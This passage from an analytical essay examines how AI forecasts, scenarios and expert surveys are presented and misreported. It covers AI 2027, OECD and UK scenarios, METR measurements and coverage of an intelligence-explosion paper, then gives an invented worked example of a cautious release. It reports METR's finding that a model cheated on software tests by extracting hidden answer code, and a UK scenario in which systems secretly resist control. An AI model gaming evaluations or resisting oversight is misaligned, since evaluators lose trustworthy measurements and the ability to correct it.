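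Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. He accepts that a vaguer account would have been more likely to come true, but he thinks it is worth working through specific hypotheses even when any one of them is unlikely. The AI Futures Project also called the story one of many possible futures and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

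AI 2027 states its uncertainty in boxes beside the narrative. According to one box, the progress described for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, so a year's events might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The story's dated headings don't show this range. In the trust experiments, changing the width of a range hardly changed how uncertain readers thought a number was, and many readers of AI 2027 may never have seen the range at all.

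The scenario's detail helps people compare it with events, which would be hard to do with a vague one. In August 2026 the authors estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They judged that the section on coding in early 2026 had held up well, but that the mid-2026 section, in which China concentrates its AI companies and computing power in one national effort, looked wrong. The authors assessed their own work and chose the measures, so outsiders should repeat the exercise.

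AI 2027 is probably most useful to policymakers as a source of questions, such as what a government should do when the evidence against a powerful model is worrying but inconclusive and a rival is close behind. That question is worth preparing for even if the particular path it describes is improbable.

### The attack on the timeline model

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the timeline model on an online forum. He mainly criticized a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1). The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date, whatever time horizon it starts from.

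The starting point matters little on this curve. Sixteen doublings take 37 months and turn a horizon of 15 minutes into about eight years of full-time work. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but only about eight months. When a Reddit user made that absurd change in the simulation, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, while the median moved to 2035. The early mode presumably came from the runs that used this curve, since the simulation also included ordinary exponential growth. The mode, which gave the scenario its title, was therefore less sensitive than the median to something as basic as current AI's horizon.

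The physicist also pointed out that the authors had fixed the 10% figure without a range, and he found their arguments for it weak. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and agreed to several changes. The authors still maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to build something better. They added that the curve had a much smaller role in their preferred model, which was based on benchmarks and gaps.

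In July 2025 the group revised its forecast, pushing the median back by about a year and a half. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that month, partly because of corrections to the model. Some of the change that newspapers reported in January therefore came from the authors fixing their own mistakes, and would have been a fair subject for a critical article. Lifland wrote in 2026 that his adjusted date of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the model's original output of December 2028.

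The authors' other defence is that the story did not depend on the model. Kokotajlo says that he first chose 2027 because it was his median, which he based on general arguments and a crude early version of the benchmarks model. The later modelling served mainly as a check, although he would have rewritten the story if it had made 2027 look implausible. The team put perhaps 5% as much effort into the timeline model as into the scenario, and very few reviewers looked at the model.

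On this defence, the date was mainly an expert's judgement, so a flaw in the simulation does less damage to it. But that makes the website's presentation harder to justify, because it supported the date with charts and research supplements. People who took the date for the output of a thoroughly reviewed model gave it too much weight. A sentence beside the charts about the order in which the work was done would have told them how the authors had arrived at 2027.

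### Who read it

By the group's own count, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The best-documented reader in government is the US vice-president, JD Vance. The Guardian wrote that he appeared to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing competition with China over AI, and Axios later stated that he had read it. Neither outlet reported what he concluded or whether he took 2027 as a prediction, and there is no public evidence that the scenario changed a particular decision.

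## Official reports and expert surveys on the future of AI

Five people at a nonprofit wrote AI 2027. In 2026, official bodies published their own AI scenarios after consulting dozens of experts, but declined to say how likely any scenario was. Researchers who survey experts do publish probabilities, but summaries can easily omit the conditions attached to them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) has the widest backing of the official reports. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an economic research body run by mostly wealthy countries) each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. According to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the report uses scenarios developed by the OECD for the years to 2030.

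### Four trajectories from the OECD

For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research, interviewed nine specialists and extrapolated past trends. They rated the AI systems in each of their scenarios on nine abilities, from language to robotics, using a scale on which 5 is roughly human level. They also used METR's measure to estimate the length of software tasks that the best systems would complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030.

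| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

The last row relies on a shrinking doubling time, the feature that a physicist had attacked in the model behind AI 2027.

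Policy is only one possible cause of the outcome in each of these scenarios. Progress might stall because current methods reach a limit, because investors withdraw, or because governments stop it, deliberately or by accident. A minister therefore can't estimate a policy's effect by comparing two scenarios, as an epidemiologist could with two branches of Report 9, which differ by policy.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four scenarios because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. When they asked their experts what to expect by 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios, though some experts also found a plateau or a rapid acceleration plausible. They report this leaning towards the middle on page 40, but the executive summary says only that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of the four, so readers who stop there will probably give them equal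 weight.

Short summaries of the international report preserved its range of scenarios fairly well. Trowers & Hamlins listed all four scenarios and called them plausible. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* included the possibility that AI might slow or plateau. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* opened with growing risks, such as cyber misuse, but did not present the fastest scenario as the expected one. These were specialist organisations writing for interested readers, so they are an easy test of whether summaries preserve the range. The scenarios also gave no death toll or date for a catastrophe that could become a headline, which probably helped.

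### The British government's five futures

On 15 June 2026 the British government published its own set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser and a former co-chair of SPI-M-O, wrote in the foreword that they "are not predictions".

The method dates from 2023. Officials and more than 70 experts chose five important uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded combinations whose outcomes were inconsistent, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, officials separated job losses from the spread of AI, making six uncertainties, and rewrote all the scenarios. Progress slows in two of them, continues in two and takes off in one. Because the experts had voted for variety, one take-off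 scenario in five does not mean a 20% chance of a take-off.

In the take-off scenario, the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and secretly aim to resist control. It scores 5 out of 5 for capability and 1 out of 5 for security. No other scenario reaches that level of capability, so officials can't use the set to compare very fast progress under good and bad security. The COVID-19 hub's two-by-two design allowed that kind of comparison. Covering every combination of six uncertainties would take far too many scenarios, but adding one with very fast progress and good security would have allowed this comparison.

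The scenarios exclude any action by the UK government, so that departments can use them to test policies. They include choices by others, such as an American partnership between the state and AI companies. This division is sensible because ministers control only their own policy, but it means that every scenario assumes no mitigation by Britain. One of the main findings is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". A headline that left out "without government intervention" would omit the condition on which the finding depends, as would a headline saying that COVID-19 would kill 510,000 people.

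The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods outside the scope of its scenario work and argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". It still describes some likelihoods in words, for example that AI systems "will likely" be more autonomous by 2030. Even its slowest scenarios assume that AI keeps improving, whereas the OECD's scenarios allow for a plateau.

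The plateau scenario needs a higher figure, though. Hobbs and colleagues published the scenario in February 2026, using evidence up to October 2025, and it has progress stalling at four-hour software tasks. The British authors cite METR's estimate that leading systems could already handle 12-hour tasks by that month. AI could still plateau at a higher level.

The health department's use of the British set shows how scenarios without probabilities can lose their original range when they are adapted. Its officials treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption, so they dropped the two slow scenarios, kept the three with continued or accelerating progress, and extended those to more extreme conditions. This is defensible for a stress test, but a hospital planner who sees only the adapted version cannot tell that the original set included slower progress as a plausible outcome. The climate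 scenario RCP8.5 became "business as usual" in much the same way.

The three official reports are also not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. Bengio, who chairs the international report, was one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper, and Clare and Prunkl contributed to that paper. Another interviewee worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped write the British scenarios.

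### A median year with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and members of the public for numerical forecasts. In April and May 2026, it asked them when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

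In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the year this would happen if it did. A heading in the report combines the two answers as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", without the condition. The text underneath states the condition correctly.

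The median expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, assuming the panel agrees before 2100. That agreement has an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%. This happens when the middle column reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is halfway between its figures for 2050 and 2065, so the median is about 2057.

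Because the date is conditional, the heading could also stay the same after the experts changed their minds. If they raised their 80% to 90% next year and kept the conditional median at 2050, the unconditional median would move about four years earlier, to roughly 2053.

Even 2057 is only an approximation, because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the experts' overall forecasts. Suppose three experts give chances of 100%, 80% and 10% that AGI arrives before 2100, and chances of 20%, 50% and 90% that, if it does, it arrives by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 40% and 9%, with a median of 20%. The institute could avoid this problem by calculating each expert's overall forecast first and then publishing the median.

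Asking about agreement among panellists is practical because somebody has to decide whether AGI has arrived, but it makes the answer a forecast of opinion, which may lag behind the technology. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute previously revised that post and the accompanying report after critics found an error involving a similar question, framed as a prediction about predictions.

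Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that a February blog post left out nuance found in the full report. Good Judgment is hardly neutral, because it promotes the work of superforecasters and the question was when AI would overtake them.

### One AI model, three task lengths

A measurement of the present can also depend on a hidden condition. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, under three rules.

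| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all, with those attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting them all as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it learns most from.

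The test's tasks were too short to confirm a horizon of 71 or 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that they take people between a few minutes and a day. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals, which is less precise than any of the numbers but better supported.

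A time horizon of 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings above one of 11.3 hours. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule alone shifts an extrapolated forecast by about a year and a half, as much as Kokotajlo's forecast moved between January and April 2026.

Reporters covered METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol well. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the main caveat in its headline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating, then gave the range and METR's warning. These reporters had an easier job than those covering an epidemic projection, because the cheating was more newsworthy than any of the three numbers. METR had also put all three numbers in one paragraph of its summary, so anyone copying the largest would also see the others.

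### Coverage of the paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026 the press reported on the paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

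According to a summary of the argument on the website of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI. Because AI systems can run as many copies, automating this work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These automated researchers would build better systems, which would in turn do better research. Anthropic reported in August that AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

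The summary says that the explosion "could" happen, calls the evidence "preliminary", and reports that "some experts" think full automation could come within the next few years. It is much firmer about what to do, saying that policymakers "urgently need to understand and prepare for this possibility". An uncertain risk can still justify urgent preparation, since preparing later might be impossible, but a headline rarely has room for both the uncertainty and the urgency.

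Several reports used the paper's warning about a closing window. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*, a Romanian article based on the Guardian's, the window for action could close once an intelligence explosion begins. Stan's (2026) headline, *The window for action may close*, left out this condition, so readers might think the window is already closing. Olson's (2026) headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, changed the condition from an intelligence explosion to AI beginning to improve itself. Anthropic's figures show that AI already helps to improve AI, so a reader could conclude that this condition has been met.

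Other reports made the turning point sound closer or more certain. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, wrote that the researchers thought most complex, months-long AI research projects could be automated within two years. GovAI's summary attributes its forecast to "some experts" and gives a less precise date. The Korean headline called the intelligence explosion a threat to humanity, whereas the article presented extinction as the most extreme outcome of losing control.

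InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report, calls an intelligence explosion an uncertain possibility. Citing Axios, it lists three things that might slow or prevent one: limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns from research. GovAI's summary mentions two of these obstacles but says that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome them. Both accounts are consistent with saying that an explosion "could" happen, but GovAI's gives readers more reason to expect one.

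MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) reported to Russian readers that the authors considered the consequences uncertain, though it once called the intelligence explosion an "information explosion". This uncertainty differs from the one InfoCom raised. An intelligence explosion might never begin, or it might begin but take a long time to affect the economy, for example because factories need new supply chains. Policymakers need to know about both possibilities, because a government might respond to the first by monitoring AI companies and to the second by planning for several speeds of change.

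### What epidemic modellers have that AI forecasters lack

Epidemiologists can study hundreds of past outbreaks. They know how an epidemic grows because they have observed infected people passing diseases on to others, and they can compare a projection with the number of cases a few weeks later. Even with these advantages, the COVID-19 hub's ranges were too narrow.

No society has yet automated its AI research, so there is no data on how often this leads to an explosion. Hobbs and colleagues had to illustrate their four patterns with other technologies. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off around 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed, computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster. These examples show that each pattern can occur, but not which one AI will follow.

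Trials have tested only part of the proposed mechanism, and most of the doubt is about whether the model's structure is right. Hobbs and colleagues cite a set of trials in which programmers with AI assistants completed tasks at a 26% higher rate. In another trial, experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so neither result is a good estimate for late 2026. The developers' mistake is still a reason to be cautious about companies' own reports of how much AI helps them. Faster programming also may not speed up research by the same amount if researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

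Some forecasts can be checked quickly. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts were evidently too cautious on this question. But accuracy about coding tests doesn't establish accuracy about whether AI will escape human control, for which there is no comparable test. The June evaluation also shows that tests can stop producing usable results.

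### Whether probabilities help

The official bodies' refusal to give numbers is reasonable. Without past cases, a probability of catastrophe summarises someone's judgement, and readers may mistake it for a measurement. Events will also do little to test it, because the arrival of AGI cannot be repeated, whereas an epidemiologist can check hundreds of forecast intervals against outcomes. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of disaster and another gives 1%, a future without a disaster is almost equally compatible with both.

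Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from AI company leaders. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a single median shows.

But when scenarios come without probabilities, users supply their own, as climate scientists warned in 2001. British health officials in effect did this when they dropped the scenarios with slow AI progress, and the scenarios included no estimates to compare with their own. "Plausible" is also too vague to guide spending when it covers everything from a plateau to superintelligence.

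Rough probabilities can be enough for a decision, even when experts disagree widely. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm if AI progress took off. It is worth buying if the chance of a take-off is above 5%. If experts' estimates range from 10% to 60%, ministers can buy it without deciding which experts are right. But if the estimates range from 0.5% to 30%, the decision depends on which experts ministers believe, and they couldn't tell this from a published median of 8%.

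## Rules for publishing scenarios, applied to an example

A minister can tell whether experts' disagreement affects her decision only if the summary she reads includes the branches and their probabilities. Guidance for British officials is the closest thing to a rulebook for such summaries. It does not bind independent AI groups, but they could adopt most of it.

### What the guidance asks for

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) sets out how departments should produce and check models. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice that officials must either follow or explain ignoring. It requires analysts to describe any limitations on the use of their work and someone independent of them to check it. It only advises keeping track of versions and setting a review or a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis. The guidance is weakest on readers.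 For models with several groups of users, analysts "may consider" testing whether each group understands the results. The Government Analysis Function credits the book with changing how officials check their work, but doesn't report any test of whether it led to better decisions.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Standards for the Public Use of Statistics, Data and Wider Analysis* cover how public bodies use analysis in public. Public bodies should publish an analysis before they quote it or at the same time. They must not take figures out of context or place undue certainty on them, and they should act early to prevent misuse. The regulator applies these standards to speeches, interviews and social media posts as well as press releases, and counts ministers and their special advisers among those responsible. It also suggests "pre-bunking", or correcting a likely misreading before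 anyone makes it.

Two other sources have no official standing. In a 2020 manifesto in *Nature*, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to examine their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, be open about the interests behind a model, think about the consequences of producing a number, and admit what they don't know. Baruch Fischhoff, writing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that experts owe decision-makers a candid account of how far to trust their findings. He wants them to give a numerical probability for an event defined precisely enough to check later. When people hear a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, he says, they understand the 70% but are unsure whether it refers to part of the day, part of the area or any rain at the weather station. He also advises experts to have a few people like the intended readers paraphrase a message before it goes out.

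Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, wrote 25 guidelines for discussing worst cases. *Worst Case Scenarios* (Sandman, 2004) tells officials to pair "awful" with "unlikely" whenever they use either word. They should also show the most likely case and some intermediate ones beside the worst, and announce in advance which warning signs would make them more worried. For bird flu, the signs might be birds infecting people, then people infecting each other, then the virus spreading efficiently between people. Officials who have published such a list can raise the alarm later without seeming to have changed their minds.

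Sandman bases most of this on his experience with clients. He also cites a 1990s study in which neighbours of chemical plants became calmer, and thought an accident less likely, after hearing about the emergency plans. But those neighbours also learned what to do in an accident, and few readers of an AI scenario will learn what to do if it happens.

### An invented release

Everything in the following example is invented. A research group studies AI systems that can break into hospital computers without human help. It projects how long such attacks would close emergency departments in 2028, in a country that has 400 of them. The model multiplies the number of successful attacks by an average closure of five days. The group's first summary is a poor one:

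> AI-powered cyberattacks could close emergency departments for up to 3,000 days in 2028, researchers warn. The projections are subject to considerable uncertainty, but urgent action is needed.

Each statement is defensible, but they would mislead most readers. The 3,000 days is the top of the range in the worst of four branches, where attack tools become free to download and hospitals add no defences. The group gives free tools a 30% chance, and only 5% of the model's runs in that branch exceed 3,000 days. By the group's own figures, the chance that tools become free and closures exceed 3,000 days is therefore 1.5%, even assuming no hospital adds defences. The unit is also unclear, because the figure is a total across all 400 departments, an average of seven or eight days each, but "3,000 days" sounds like eight years.

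The revised summary is longer:

> This is version 1, dated 2 November 2026, and it expires after 30 June 2027. If AI attack tools become free to download by June 2027 and hospitals add no new defences, the model projects 1,200 days of emergency department closures in 2028, an average of three days per department. If hospitals do add new defences, it projects 300 days. The group thinks there is about a 30% chance that the tools become free by June 2027. This is a judgement, and its members' estimates ranged from 15% to 50%. The group gives no probability for the defences because the government will decide on those.

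| Total days of closure in 2028 | Tools stay restricted (about 70%) | Tools become free (about 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new defences | 200 (80–500) | 1,200 (500–3,000) |
| New defences by June 2027 | 80 (30–200) | 300 (120–800) |
| Difference | 120 | 900 |

> The ranges cover 90% of the model's runs but don't account for the model's main weakness, which is that it treats every attack as separate. Many hospitals use the same software supplier, so one attack could close dozens of departments at once, and the totals may be too low. The group will change the projections if hospital records show that closures last longer or shorter than five days on average. It will change the 30% if a free AI system passes its published hacking test. If the government orders the defences, the second row will apply, with its numbers unchanged.

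The table has the same two-by-two design as the COVID-19 hub's ninth round. Like Report 9, it leaves out voluntary action. Some hospitals would probably buy defences without an order, just as many people would have stayed at home without a lockdown, so the difference between the rows overstates what an order would achieve. The group should say so in the full paper, and also in the summary if the overstatement is large enough to change the decision.

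The group could accept the headline "New defences would prevent 60–75% of hospital closures from AI attacks, model projects". It is accurate whether or not the tools become free, so it doesn't need the 30%. But it leaves out how serious the threat is, and many editors will want a number of days. The group could offer them "AI attacks could close emergency departments for three days each if hacking tools spread and hospitals don't prepare". This is clumsier, and an editor short of space might well cut both conditions after "each".

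### How well supported each choice is

| Choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Put the condition in the same sentence as the number | Case experience. The trials of caveats used health news, not scenarios |
| Show all the branches in one table | Case experience, mainly from Report 9 and the COVID-19 hub |
| Say whether the branches have probabilities, and whose they are | Experiments on probability words, and experience with bird flu. The experiments did not use policy branches |
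| Name the main structural doubt | Case experience, and one experiment in which a vague warning cancelled a gain in trust |
| Date the version and say when it expires | Case experience, mainly the chart of October 2020 |
| Say in advance what would change the figures | Judgement only |

A table of branches has not always prevented misreporting, and it will probably help most on the first page. Report 9 had such a table deep inside the report, and news sites still reported a retraction. Similarly, the Institute of Medicine found that the US Environmental Protection Agency often put its uncertainty analyses in appendices and did not always include the ranges in its summaries.

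Naming one specific doubt is also better supported than using the general phrase "subject to considerable uncertainty". A reader who learns that hospitals share suppliers can ask which ones, and can tell that the error would make the projection too low.

### The update notice

Four months later, the group has new data and the government has made a decision. If the group published only its latest figure for free tools, 240 days, reporters could compare it with the original 1,200 and write that researchers had cut their estimate by 80%. The group publishes this notice instead:

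> Version 2 (1 March 2027) replaces version 1. New evidence from hospital records shows that closures last four days on average, not five, so all four projections are one fifth lower. In February the government ordered hospitals to install the new defences by June. The order did not change any projection, but if hospitals meet the deadline, the last two rows below will apply. The 30% chance that attack tools become free and the doubt about shared suppliers are unchanged.

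| Branch | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No new defences, tools restricted | 200 | 160 |
| No new defences, tools free | 1,200 | 960 |
| New defences, tools restricted | 80 | 64 |
| New defences, tools free | 300 | 240 |

How much of the fall from 1,200 to 240 days is attributed to each cause depends on the order of the calculation. Applying the new records first attributes 240 days to the evidence and 720 to the defences, while applying the defences first changes those figures to 60 and 900. Printing both versions of every branch avoids this problem. The headline about preventing 60–75% of closures is still correct, because the new evidence reduced every branch by the same proportion.

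The AI Futures Project needed a notice like this in January 2026, with a further line for its change of statistic.

### Whether editors and politicians will cooperate

The most obvious objection is that modellers don't write the headlines or the speeches. The record of the British rules supports it. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Intelligent transparency* (2025) describes a check of government press releases from one week in July. Only 17% named the source of their figures, and just under 10% linked to it. If press officers skip something this simple, they are unlikely to preserve a condition and a range. (The check measured compliance, so it doesn't show whether readers of the better releases understood more.)

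The same review surveyed the chief statisticians of departments and devolved governments. Of the 18 who replied, 16 said that statisticians in their organisation followed the principles well, but only eight said so of the wider organisation. Fourteen named special advisers as a group that needed the most support. PublicTechnology's *‘Simple hygiene’* (2024) reports that Ed Humpherson, who heads the regulator, thought the regulator's 2022 guidance had worked "in part". In November 2025, Young was still writing to ministers about making openness the default (*Transparency and a refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics*, 2025).

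Careful wording can remove the excuse for an accidental misreading, though it can't prevent a determined one. It can also give fact-checkers something to quote, as the Imperial team's table did in 2020. A group that expects a particular misreading can reply to it in advance, as in the invented release's sentence about the government's order.

### Whether caveats delay action

Some campaigners fear that a minister who reads "about 30%" will decide to wait. Kreps and Kriner's experiments offer them some evidence, since the most alarming messages about COVID-19 models produced the most support for using the models. Sandman argues that people forgive a false alarm more readily than a failure to warn, as they do with smoke detectors. If he is right, organisations that issue warnings have little to lose by exaggerating.

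He nevertheless offers a rule that scenario writers could adopt. They may describe the worst case as vividly as they like, but they may not pretend that it is likely or that they are sure of it. An improbable disaster can still justify precautions, so stating its probability honestly doesn't have to weaken the case for acting. He cites the American warnings about Iraqi weapons as a case where officials claimed more confidence than they had.

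Sandman also believes that undecided people tend to argue against whichever side a speaker stresses. If they are told how terrible an accident would be, they reply that it is very unlikely. If he is right, a release that only stresses the danger could make some readers dismiss it. His evidence is anecdotal, mostly from meetings between factory representatives and neighbours, and he admits that exploiting the effect may seem manipulative.

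The minister can see what to do from the condition "if hospitals add no new defences", and by when from the June date, so the condition is not really a caveat. A list of ten limitations could well slow her down, which is a good reason to include in the summary only those that might change her decision.

### Whether 30% is false precision

Nobody can measure the chance that attack tools will become free, so printing "30%" may suggest knowledge that the group doesn't have. Fischhoff replies that people misunderstand words more often than numbers. He recalls a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When the analyst Sherman Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1.

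That is a good argument against vague words, but it isn't a reason to trust the 30%. Fischhoff contrasts weather forecasters, whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, with foreign policy experts, who tend to be overconfident. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have no comparable track record, so they should say that the number is a judgement and show how far they disagree.

The minister may not need a precise figure. Based on the last row of the branch table, defences that cost as much as 200 days of closure are worth buying if the chance of free tools is above about 10%. Everyone in the group puts that chance at 15% or more. If the defences cost as much as 450 days of closure, the threshold would be about 42%, which is within the range of the group's estimates.

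### Briefing officials before publication

Unlike a general release, a private briefing lets officials ask questions, and the modellers can learn from those questions what the officials have misunderstood. Sandman adds that partner organisations deserve to hear about a danger they will have to deal with before the public does. The invented group would therefore warn the health ministry, the hospitals and perhaps the software suppliers, who could fix some weaknesses before attackers read about them.

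The drawback is that officials get the figures before anyone else can check them, as happened with the British chart of October 2020. They may quote the most convenient branch first, or press the group to soften its wording.

The British guidance, from the Government Analysis Function, also accepts that a department may withhold a model if people might change their behaviour after hearing about it. Most warnings are meant to change behaviour, so this exception could cover the models that most need outside scrutiny.

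A reasonable compromise is to brief officials a day or two ahead, using the same document the public will get. The group would then publish the list of people it briefed and any changes they asked for. If a minister quoted a figure early, the group would release everything that day. The Office for Statistics Regulation already expects public bodies to publish analysis once someone refers to it, ideally on the same day. Details that would help an attacker could stay private for longer, provided the group states in the public version what kind of information is missing. Two days won't be long enough to repair much software, but a longer delay would give officials more time to use the figures before the public can check them.
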